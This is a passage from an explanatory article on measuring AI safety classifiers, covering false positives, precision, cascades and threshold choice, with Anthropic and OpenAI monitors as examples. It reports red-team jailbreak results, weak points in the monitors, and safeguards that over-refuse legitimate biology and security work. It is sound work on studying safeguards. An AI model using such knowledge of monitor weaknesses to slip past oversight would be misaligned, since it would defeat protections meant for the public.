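This argument works well for people who mostly write software, but less well for biologists, whose queries nearly all went to Opus. Biologists may be no worse off than before the launch, but they lose whatever the stronger model could have added. Anthropic describes that benefit as large, and says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Programmes that give vetted researchers fuller access reduce that loss for the people they admit.

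A fallback can also affect more than the flagged question. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the same text may trigger the classifier again after the switch. For developers using the API, automatic switching is off by default, so one false positive can leave their program without an answer. A test that counts flagged queries treats both cases equally.

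### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, keeping the August biology safeguards and loosening the cybersecurity ones. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the result in one place as 60% fewer false positives, and in another as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct.

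Anthropic says part of the reduction came from letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. According to the system card, this applies to source code, but searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities is still blocked because attackers do it more often. Fable 5's rules had restricted searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. Flagging such a search of source code was therefore correct in August but a false positive in September.

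A policy change can reduce the number of flags without making the classifier any better at telling harmful queries from benign ones. If 40 of every 100 flags came from searches that a developer then decided to allow, flags could fall by 40% even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before on other queries.

For cybersecurity, though, Anthropic does report results on both harmful and benign requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the ceiling on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, and they blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. Together, these results are much better evidence of improvement than a drop in flags alone. But because the classifiers scored at the ceiling, the test can't show whether they became worse at catching harder queries.

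The same system card shows how looking only at benign requests can mislead. Sonnet 5, a less capable model with its own safeguards, blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1. But Anthropic notes that Sonnet 5 did not catch all the forbidden requests to search compiled programs, so its lower block rate does not show that it has the better classifier.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable 5.2 keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and Anthropic has expanded its access programmes for vetted users. The help page that covers 5.2 still lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as areas where a large fraction of queries fall back, and Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work.

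### One model, three very different rates

Even with a fixed policy, the false positive rate can range from near 0% to near 100% depending on the test queries. Anthropic and two outside testers each measured how often the launch version of Fable 5 fell back or refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports the outside results.

| Tester | What it counted | Share that triggered the safeguards |
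|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User sessions on all topics | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index of ten general tests | About 8% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

None of these figures is strictly a false positive rate, since the testers didn't remove queries that the policy was meant to block. The figures are still compatible, because they cover different mixes of queries. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, the ten-test index includes some science, and Vals AI's figure covers only the two subjects that the safeguards targeted.

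Anthropic's 5% is a share of sessions, but Mowshowitz treats it as a share of queries. The share of queries that triggered a fallback was probably lower. For example, if each query independently has a 0.5% chance of triggering a fallback, a session of ten queries has about a 5% chance of at least one.

### Ordinary traffic and benign lookalikes

A sample of ordinary traffic best shows how often the average user encounters a false positive. Anthropic has measured refusals on production traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, which include Fable's. Ordinary traffic is mostly requests for help with code, emails and homework, which almost any hazard classifier will pass. The measured rate is therefore low, and the sample contains few of the benign queries that a classifier is likely to confuse with hazardous ones.

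Tests designed for other purposes can produce similar evidence. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 and 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, the safeguards intervened on some tasks, and Anthropic scored those tasks as zero. Few OSWorld tasks are likely to be dangerous, so most of the interventions were probably false positives. A count of the interventions would have been useful alongside the benchmark score.

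Researchers use harmless queries that resemble harmful ones to provoke false positives. XSTest (2023) has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 machine-written prompts. It puts about 1,000 of these in a harder set because several leading models had refused them, so a high refusal rate on that set partly reflects this selection.

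Both benchmarks were built mainly to test chatbots' own refusals across many subjects. Testing a biology classifier requires benign lookalikes that take some knowledge of biology to recognise, such as RefusalBench's matched protein-design prompts or some of BioTIER's benign questions.

The false positive rate on a lookalike set will usually be much higher than on ordinary traffic, and converting one rate into the other requires knowing how common lookalikes are among real queries. Averaging lookalikes with easier prompts also hides which kind the model refused. GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7% of BioTIER's 144 benign prompts, or about seven. Ten of the 24 benign themes are close to dangerous topics, which would be 60 prompts if the themes are equal in size. The 4.7% average could therefore mean that Astra refused about 12% of the lookalikes and none of the other prompts, or about 5% of each.

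A test with benign queries must also use the version of the system that users get. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive subjects. That result is for the model without Fable's classifiers, so it doesn't measure the false positive rate for people using Fable 5.1.

### Professionals' real queries

Hazard classifiers are most likely to wrongly flag people whose work resembles the harm the classifiers are meant to prevent. Their questions are longer and more technical than most benign test queries written to resemble harmful ones, and often include files or code. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested on this kind of material by sampling cybersecurity sessions from two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and using a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones.

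These sessions are more realistic than prompts written for a test, but selecting only purely defensive ones probably makes them easier to classify. A security engineer may demonstrate an attack before fixing the flaw that allowed it, and that session might be excluded. Leaving out mixed sessions would lower the measured false positive rate, much as leaving out unclear harmful queries can raise measured recall. If the language model wrongly labels some harmful sessions as defensive, blocking them will also be counted as a false positive.

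Anthropic's separate test on vulnerability searches probably has the opposite bias. Anthropic took the sessions from traffic that its monitoring probes had sampled as vulnerability discovery. If the probes missed some harmless searches because they didn't look suspicious, the sample contains too many suspicious-looking ones, and its block rate would be higher than the rate for all harmless searches.

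A similar test in biology could use real sessions from vaccine developers and toxicologists. The result would depend heavily on the labels, because Fable's policy restricts much of these researchers' work. If the policy restricts 90 of a vaccine developer's 100 queries and the classifier flags exactly those 90, the false positive rate under the policy is 0%, but the developer can use the model for only ten queries. The tester should therefore publish both the false positive rate under the policy and the share of all legitimate professional queries that the classifier flags.

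Both figures are most useful when the tester reports them separately for each user group. The next example, also invented, assumes every session is legitimate.

| Type of session | Sessions | With a fallback | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Cybersecurity | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 425 | 4.3% |

The total would satisfy a promise to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions, but biologists would find the model almost useless for their work. Halving the rate for everything else would lower the total to 3.8% without helping them. An organisation can also use group rates to estimate the rate for its own staff. A hospital where half the sessions concern biology and the rest are ordinary office work should expect a fallback in about 45% of its sessions, ten times the published average.

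## How many flags are false alarms in real traffic?

A classifier with a 1% false positive rate flags 1% of benign conversations, which is different from 1% of its flags being false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is the precision, and it depends heavily on how common harmful conversations are. When harmful conversations are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the classifier has high recall and a low false positive rate.

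### The base rate

Every flag is either a correct detection or a false alarm. As shares of all traffic, correct detections equal the prevalence times the recall, and false alarms equal the benign share times the false positive rate. Dividing the correct detections by all flags gives:

precision = prevalence × recall / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

Suppose users have a million nuclear-related conversations with a chatbot, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A classifier with 94.8% recall, the rate Anthropic's nuclear classifier achieved in its test, would flag 948 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and miss 52. The number of false alarms would depend on its false positive rate among the 999,000 benign conversations.

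| False positive rate | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 948 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 948 | 999 | 49% |
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 3.5% | 948 | 34,965 | 2.6% |

The 3.5% false positive rate is the upper limit implied by Anthropic's test, in which the classifier raised no false alarms on roughly 85 benign prompts. That result is compatible with every row of the table, so we can't tell from it whether nine in ten flags would be correct or fewer than three in 100. If each flag took five minutes to review, reviewers would need about 160 hours at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 3,000 hours at 3.5%.

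Lowering the false positive rate would improve precision more than raising recall would. At a false positive rate of 1%, raising recall from 94.8% to 100% would increase precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Halving the false positive rate instead would increase precision to 16%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small office's computers produce a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. Even if the software caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With a recall of 70%, the false share would rise to 42%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such software more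 than the detection rate does.

Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms, including the real ones. Axelsson knew of no experiments on intrusion detection, so relied on indirect evidence from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The same concern applies to staff who review flagged conversations, but not to an automatic block, which works the same way however many false alarms came before.

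Precision can also be low even when few users get blocked. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half the flags in the example are wrong, but someone with a benign nuclear question has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flagged. Precision matters more when a flag leads to a ban or lets staff read a private conversation, because low precision then means that a large share of those actions would be mistakes.

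The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of harmful conversations for each benign one:

odds that a flag is correct = odds that a conversation is harmful × (recall / false positive rate)

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the odds that a flagged conversation is harmful are 1/999 × 948, or about 0.95, which is nearly even. If harmful conversations were ten times rarer, the odds would be about ten times lower and precision would fall from 49% to 9%. Overestimating the prevalence by a factor of ten therefore distorts the estimated precision as much as underestimating the false positive rate by a factor of ten.

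A company can estimate a live classifier's precision without guessing the prevalence by having experts read a random sample of flagged conversations and count the harmful ones. If about half of 400 sampled flags were correct, the margin of error would be five percentage points either way.

### Matching the rate to the traffic

The prevalence and the false positive rate have to be measured on the same population. Suppose the million nuclear-related conversations are part of 100 million on all subjects, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the benign nuclear-related conversations but no other benign ones. Its 9,990 false alarms are 1% of benign nuclear-related conversations but 0.01% of all benign conversations. If all 1,000 harmful conversations are nuclear-related, the prevalence is one in 1,000 among nuclear-related conversations and one in 100,000 overall.

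| Prevalence taken from | False positive rate taken from | Calculated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-related conversations | Nuclear-related conversations | 9% |
| All conversations | All conversations | 9% |
| Nuclear-related conversations | All conversations | 90% |
| All conversations | Nuclear-related conversations | 0.1% |

The true precision is 9%, so about nine in ten flags are false alarms. Applying the company's false positive rate for all traffic to nuclear questions would wrongly suggest that about 90% of flags are correct.

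Measured rates can differ this much too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first classifiers trained from a written constitution. The researchers took one version, designed to flag only information about chemical weapons, and ran it on several kinds of material that they treated as harmless.

| Material | Share the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
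| Random conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| Chemistry-related queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% |

The rate for graduate-level questions is nearly 70 times the rate for ordinary conversations. The comparison is inexact because the rates for conversations and user queries count only the refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own. The 3.4% may also include some correct blocks, since the researchers used a language model to select queries about chemistry but didn't check that they were harmless.

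The 0.38% is the wrong rate for estimating how many flags on chemists' conversations would be false alarms. But exam questions aren't real traffic either, so a research chemist wouldn't necessarily have a quarter of their queries blocked. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lacked the chemistry knowledge to judge difficult questions. In their tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while blocking the same share of attacks.

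### How errors combine in a cascade

A cascade can reach a low false positive rate without needing any single classifier to be that exact. A cheap classifier screens everything, a slower one checks what the cheap one flags, and in the simplest design the system blocks only what both flag. A harmful conversation has to be caught twice, and a benign one has to be wrongly flagged twice:

cascade recall = cheap classifier's recall × slow classifier's recall on the harmful conversations it receives

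cascade false positive rate = cheap classifier's false positive rate × slow classifier's false positive rate on the benign conversations it receives

As an invented example, suppose the cheap classifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 5%. The slow one, tested on all traffic, has a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 2%. If their errors are unrelated, the million nuclear conversations would go through the cascade like this:

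| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the cheap classifier | 990 | 49,950 |
| Flagged by both classifiers | 950 | 999 |

The cascade has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 49%. The slow classifier alone would have had a precision of under 5%. In the cascade, it runs on only about 5% of the conversations.

The two classifiers' errors are usually related, though. The benign conversations that the fast classifier flags tend to be the ones that look most like weapons work, and the slow classifier is likely to misclassify those more often too. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 2%, there would be 9,990 false alarms and precision would fall to 9%. This could happen even though its false positive rate on all traffic is 2%, because it would produce 19,980 false alarms if it ran on all traffic, and half of them could be among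 the conversations the fast classifier flags.

Related errors affect the cascade's recall much less than its false positive rate. The fast classifier misses 10 harmful conversations and the slow one would miss 40, so the cascade misses between 40 and 50, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Its false positive rate could range from 0% to 2%. A developer who assumes the errors are unrelated will therefore estimate recall about right but may greatly underestimate false alarms.

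Two classifiers that work in different ways may share fewer errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activations, with two classifiers that read the text. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. But the researchers measured this on attempts to get harmful answers, so it is evidence about shared misses but not about shared false positives. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers, which would be a problem if its flags led directly to refusals.

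The same caution applies to repeated flags on one account. Treating three flags as strong evidence of harm assumes that false alarms are independent of each other. If the classifier consistently misreads arms-control research, an arms-control researcher will collect flags every week, and the tenth will add little evidence to the first.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

The monitor on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is a cascade whose two parts look for different things.

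| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Anything about biology | Weaponization and high-risk dual-use help |
| Test material | A sample resembling real traffic | Deliberately hard cases |
| Labels from | An automated process | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The cascade formula requires the topical classifier's recall on dangerous content, but 96.0% is its recall on all biology. Its recall on dangerous content could be higher, if such content is usually full of biological terms, or lower, if people disguise it. So the product of the two recalls, 80%, may not be the share of dangerous content that the system catches.

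The formula also needs the reasoning monitor's recall on the dangerous content that the topical classifier passes to it in real use. OpenAI instead measured recall on a set that included attacks an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The published figures are consistent with a system recall of 94% (if the topical classifier catches 99% of dangerous content and the reasoning monitor catches 95% of what it receives) or 71% (if they catch 85% and 83.8%).

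Multiplying the precisions makes even less sense. The reasoning monitor makes the final decision, so the system's precision is the share of that monitor's flags that are correct in real use. The 64.7% precision measured in testing doesn't tell us this share, because hard cases were far more common in the test than they would be in ordinary traffic. We also can't convert it into a false positive rate, because OpenAI doesn't say what share of the test cases were harmful. The monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless cases if half the test cases were harmful, but only about 5% if a tenth were.

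The topical classifier's 73.7% is easier to apply to real traffic because the classifier was tested on similar traffic. It suggests that about a quarter of what reaches the reasoning monitor has nothing to do with biology. Unless the reasoning monitor makes the same mistake, these errors only use extra computing.

OpenAI still uses two tiers for GPT-6 Astra, and they now cover chemical and cyber risks as well as biology. The topical tier now combines several classifiers, some of which use the model's activations, and passes content to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. Combining classifiers this way raises both recall and the false positive rate, whereas a cascade lowers both. For instance, two classifiers that each had a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 5% would together have a recall of 99.8% and a false positive rate of nearly 10%, if their errors were unrelated.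 The reasoning monitor would then have to clear almost twice as much irrelevant content.

OpenAI tested Astra's monitor on borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team that the company wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in real traffic. Biology and cybersecurity experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples. OpenAI also measured the two tiers together, which is an improvement on the 2025 tests because readers don't have to combine separate recalls.

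This test set is still a poor basis for estimating precision in real use because it leaves out the ordinary conversations that make up most traffic. It may also overstate recall through partial verification bias, if investigators found some of its conversations because an earlier monitor had flagged them.

OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity monitor includes no recall or precision figures, so the comparison doesn't show how good either monitor is.

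### Anthropic's 0.38% and 0.05%

Anthropic measured both generations of its Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic. The first generation increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and the second refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the first figure is an increase in the refusal rate, while the second is the share of queries the classifier refused.

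The 0.38% is the increase over what the model already refused without classifiers, or 19 of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, notes that the increase was not statistically significant. But if the researchers compared the same conversations with and without the classifiers, and the classifiers could only add refusals, then all 19 were real additions and the true increase is not zero. The uncertainty would be about how common such refusals are in all traffic, where the 95% range is roughly 0.24% to 0.59%.

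The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on December 1, 2025. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow deployment, so it scored real queries without affecting the answers. They counted every query it would have refused, including any harmful ones. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of traffic that would have been refused by mistake, and Anthropic is slightly wrong to describe it as a refusal rate on harmless queries.

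Whether the rate is counted per query or per conversation matters more. With ten queries per conversation, refusing 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.5% of conversations, which is more than 0.38%. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real share would be lower. The first system looked only for chemical weapons, while its successor also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

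Cunningham and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They built their own version of the older design, with separate classifiers for queries and answers, and measured refusals on real traffic for it and three newer systems. They also paid people to attack each system, and classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

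| System | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

On these figures, the final system refused about a third less than the older design, but more than either of the intermediate systems. Its clearest advantage is that it adds little computing, because the probe reuses calculations that the chatbot has already made. Anthropic puts the increase at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

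In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The system refused about one in 110 of those queries, so nearly all the probe's flags had no effect on users. The final score is a weighted average of the probe and text classifier scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so a very high probe score can lead to a refusal even when the text classifier's score is low.

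The attack results only slightly favour the final system, which had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the single exchange classifier's rate, they would produce one or none about half the time. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. Attacks that got only a few questions answered didn't count as vulnerabilities, so one in 198,000 isn't a miss rate.

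No one found a universal jailbreak (a single method that gets detailed answers to all the questions) for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The 0.05% figure is for that same system. The first generation's best-known figures come from different versions. Its red teamers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but they were attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38% figure is for the later chemical-weapons version. When Anthropic let the public attack a chemical-weapons system for a week, one entrant found a universal jailbreak.

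Sharma and colleagues also built an improved classifier covering the same wider range of weapons as the prototype. It refused about 1.74% of traffic. In a test on prompts that people had written to attack the prototype, it blocked more than the prototype had, but attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

The 0.05% refusal rate limits how high precision can be for a given share of harmful queries, though none of these rates is enough to calculate it. Out of a million queries, the final system would refuse 500. For half of those refusals to be correct, at least 250 of the million queries, or one in 4,000, would have to be harmful. If only one in 100,000 were harmful, at most ten of the 500 refusals could be correct, so at least 98% would be false alarms.

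## Where should the threshold be set?

A developer who wants to miss fewer harmful queries can lower the classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then flag more harmless ones. How far to lower it depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and on how common harmful queries are, and testing the classifier doesn't measure either.

Each threshold gives the classifier a recall and a false positive rate. This pair is called an operating point, and the ROC curve plots these points for every threshold. The table shows three operating points for a hypothetical classifier that screens a million queries, 1,000 of which are harmful.

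| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful queries missed | Benign queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 50 | 19,980 |
| Low | 99% | 20% | 10 | 199,800 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches another 150 harmful queries and adds about 127 false alarms for each. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 40 more and adds about 4,500 false alarms for each. Most ROC curves flatten like this. The last few harmful queries score no higher than a great many benign ones, so the developer can't catch them without flagging those benign queries too.

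### A lower threshold or a better classifier

Changing the threshold only picks a different point on the same curve of recall against false positive rate. Retraining the classifier can shift the curve, giving higher recall at the same false positive rate. It may be unclear from a company's announcement which of these happened. In August, Anthropic illustrated its biology update with a diagram in which the classifier's boundary moves towards dual-use content. This change came from retraining, but a raised threshold would look the same in the diagram.

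In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) give a real example of both kinds of change. They trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text, using the small language models BERT and GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. They compared two thresholds for each classifier on 100 harmful and 100 benign statements. The Youden threshold maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The zero-miss threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring harmful statement. The false positive rates below follow from the published recall and precision.

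| Classifier | Recall, Youden | False positives, Youden | Recall, zero-miss | False positives, zero-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 25% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 3% | 100% | 3% |

Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 caught the last 14 harmful statements but added 53 false alarms, which cut its accuracy from 90% to 70.5%. Llama had a better trade-off between recall and false alarms, catching every harmful statement with three false alarms. Its most accurate threshold also gave full recall, because it separated harmful from harmless statements almost perfectly.

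A threshold set to miss no harmful examples in the test set depends entirely on the one with the lowest score. If that example is mislabeled and is actually harmless, the developer will flag many benign queries just to catch it. Adding more harmful examples can lower the threshold but never raise it, so more thorough testing tends to produce more false positives.

A threshold that misses none of 100 harmful examples doesn't guarantee perfect recall. A new example from the same source has about a 1% chance of scoring below the lowest of the 100. Kezins and colleagues also looked at a larger set of about 10,000 harmful statements, and each classifier gave some of them scores of 0.07 or less. The zero-miss thresholds were 0.13 for BERT, 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.80 for Llama, so each classifier would have missed the statements it scored that low. A target such as 99% recall on several hundred examples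 gives a more stable threshold because no single example determines it.

### Rules for choosing

In the invented example, the Youden rule picks the middle threshold, which has a J of 0.93, compared with about 0.8 for the other two. Like balanced accuracy, the rule gives equal weight to recall and the false positive rate, although one percentage point of recall here is ten harmful queries and one percentage point of false positive rate is 9,990 benign ones. A developer who uses the rule therefore treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without realising it. If only one query in a million were harmful, the ratio would be about a million.

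A developer can instead set a minimum recall, as OpenAI did when it required at least 95% from its biology topic classifier, and then choose the highest threshold that achieves it. Or they can set a maximum false positive rate and choose the lowest threshold that does not exceed it. Of the three thresholds in the example, only the low one meets a minimum recall of 98%, and only the high one meets a maximum false positive rate of 1%.

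A fixed minimum for recall or maximum for false positives makes sense when something outside the classifier imposes it, such as the number of flags reviewers can read in a day. Otherwise it is arbitrary, because it limits one kind of error and ignores the other. Raising recall from 97% to 98% might add 200 false positives or 100,000, and a 98% minimum would require the increase in either case.

The remaining rule is to choose the threshold with the least expected cost, which means deciding how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a query is harmful, C_FN the cost of missing a harmful query and C_FP the cost of flagging a benign one. Letting the query through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when:

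p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the cost rule:

flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any query with a probability of harm above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A query with a 0.1% chance of being harmful should trigger a flag in the first case but not in the second.

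Weighting the errors in the example by how serious they are shows how much the best threshold changes. In the weights below, a false alarm counts as 1.

| Threshold | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| High | 20,999 | 200,999 | 2,000,999 |
| Middle | 24,980 | 69,980 | 519,980 |
| Low | 200,800 | 209,800 | 299,800 |
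| Flag everything | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 |

The low threshold gives the lowest weighted total of errors when a miss has a weight of 10,000, and the high threshold does when the weight is 100. Two people who disagree only about how much weight to give a miss could therefore want false positive rates of 20% and 0.1% from the same classifier.

The prevalence of harmful queries matters as much as the harm done by each miss, since making these queries ten times rarer has nearly the same effect as making each miss a tenth as harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false positive, the middle threshold becomes the one that does the least total harm when one query in 10,000 is harmful, and the high threshold does when one in 100,000 is.

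The formula also assumes that a correct flag does no harm, which is wrong when the user is an honest researcher with a restricted question. The developer can account for this by subtracting the average harm of a correct flag from C_FN.

### What calibration the cost rule needs

The developer needs calibrated scores to apply the rule to individual queries. In real traffic, one in 10,000 queries that score 0.01% must be harmful. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign queries won't meet this condition, even if its scores are perfectly calibrated on its training data. If only one real query in 1,000 is harmful, a query that this classifier scores at 50% has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

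The developer can correct for this by multiplying the odds by the change in prevalence. In this case, a score of about 9% corresponds to a true probability of 0.01%, and a score of about 91% to a true probability of 1%. The correction works only if real harmful and benign queries resemble the ones used in training.

Checking calibration at probabilities as low as 0.01% is hard because experts would have to label 100,000 queries to find about ten harmful ones. At 1%, they would need to label only 1,000.

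A developer without calibrated scores can still find the threshold whose errors do the least total harm by counting the errors at each threshold, as in the table. The scores then only need to rank queries sensibly, but the developer still needs to know the prevalence and have estimates of recall and the false positive rate that hold in real use.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers face the same choice when they decide how high a patient's risk must be before a doctor orders a biopsy. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit for this in their 2006 paper *Decision Curve Analysis*. A patient who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at a lower risk, is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit uses that ratio to convert false alarms into the same units as correct detections:

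net benefit = true positives / all queries − (false positives / all queries) × (C_FP / C_FN)

Net benefit multiplied by a million is the number of harmful queries caught per million queries, minus a deduction for false alarms. Per million queries, the low threshold in the example catches 990 harmful ones and raises 199,800 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the deduction is about 20 and the net benefit is 970 per million. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the deduction is 1,998 and the net benefit is −1,008 per million.

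Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, so at a ratio of 100 the low threshold is worse than no classifier. At a ratio of 10,000, the high threshold has a net benefit of 800, and flagging everything has a net benefit of 900. Anyone who accepts that ratio should prefer blocking the whole subject to using this classifier at its high threshold. This is the reasoning behind launching Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked while Anthropic worked on a better classifier.

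Net benefit ranks thresholds in the same order as total harm from errors, but it makes these comparisons easier to see. Vickers and Elkin also recommended plotting it over a range of ratios, in what they call a decision curve. A company could publish this curve for its classifier without committing to a single ratio, and readers who disagreed about how bad a miss is could look up the result for their own ratio.

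### How much worse is a miss?

Modest assumptions can make a miss 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm wastes a dollar of someone's time, and one in ten million missed queries contributes decisively to a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The average miss then costs $10,000. If the disaster did $10 trillion of damage, the ratio would be a million, and flagging everything would be the cheapest option in the example.

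Fallback strengthens the case for heavy over-flagging because it means each false alarm does little harm. Over-flagging is also easier to reverse than under-flagging. A company that flags too much can loosen the classifier a few weeks later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't take back an answer that helped someone make a weapon.

The one-in-ten-million figure is the weak point because there is no data for it. If the real figure is one in a billion, the ratio is 100. The ratio is also lower if the same help is available elsewhere, since blocking an answer prevents only the harm that the user couldn't have done without it. If 99 out of 100 people who meant harm could have got equally good help from a textbook or another model, a miss would add a hundredth as much harm on average, and the best threshold in the example would change from low to high.

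This objection is strong for textbook facts and for routine security work that weaker models could also do, as in the case that led to Fable 5's suspension. It is weaker for the complex biological tasks on which, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 can outperform experts. A developer could reasonably set a low threshold for such tasks and a higher one for facts that anyone can look up.

The figure of one dollar per false alarm is also doubtful. It may be about right for a student who gets a slightly worse answer, but it seems too low for a virologist who can't use the model because every question triggers the classifier. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

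The blog post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence of competence in biology, and warns that the resulting regulation could slow the discovery of new therapies for decades. It mainly criticizes Anthropic's public statements, not its thresholds. But false alarms can also delay treatments by keeping researchers from using a model, and the harm from this could be large. A fair comparison would have to include both benefits and harms that are rare but very large.

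Frequent false alarms can also make a system less safe. Frustrated users may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, where their original provider can no longer detect misuse. False alarms can overload reviewers too. In the example, the low threshold produces 200,790 flags. If reviewers had time to read only 25,000 of them, chosen at random, they would see about 123 harmful queries. At the middle threshold, they could read all 20,930 flags and would see 950 harmful queries. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would avoid most of this loss, but it amounts to raising the threshold.

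A better classifier makes disagreement about the threshold less important. Someone most worried about misses and someone most worried about false alarms would choose very different thresholds for BERT, but they could both accept the same one for Llama. When a classifier is imprecise, neither can show that their threshold is right without defending an estimate of how common hazardous content is and a judgment of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Both figures could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

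### A threshold set on one source may fail on another

These calculations assume that a classifier's recall and false positive rate at a given threshold stay the same in use. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this assumption for detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text so that a model reading it will follow them. Developers choose thresholds for these detectors in the same way as for hazard classifiers.

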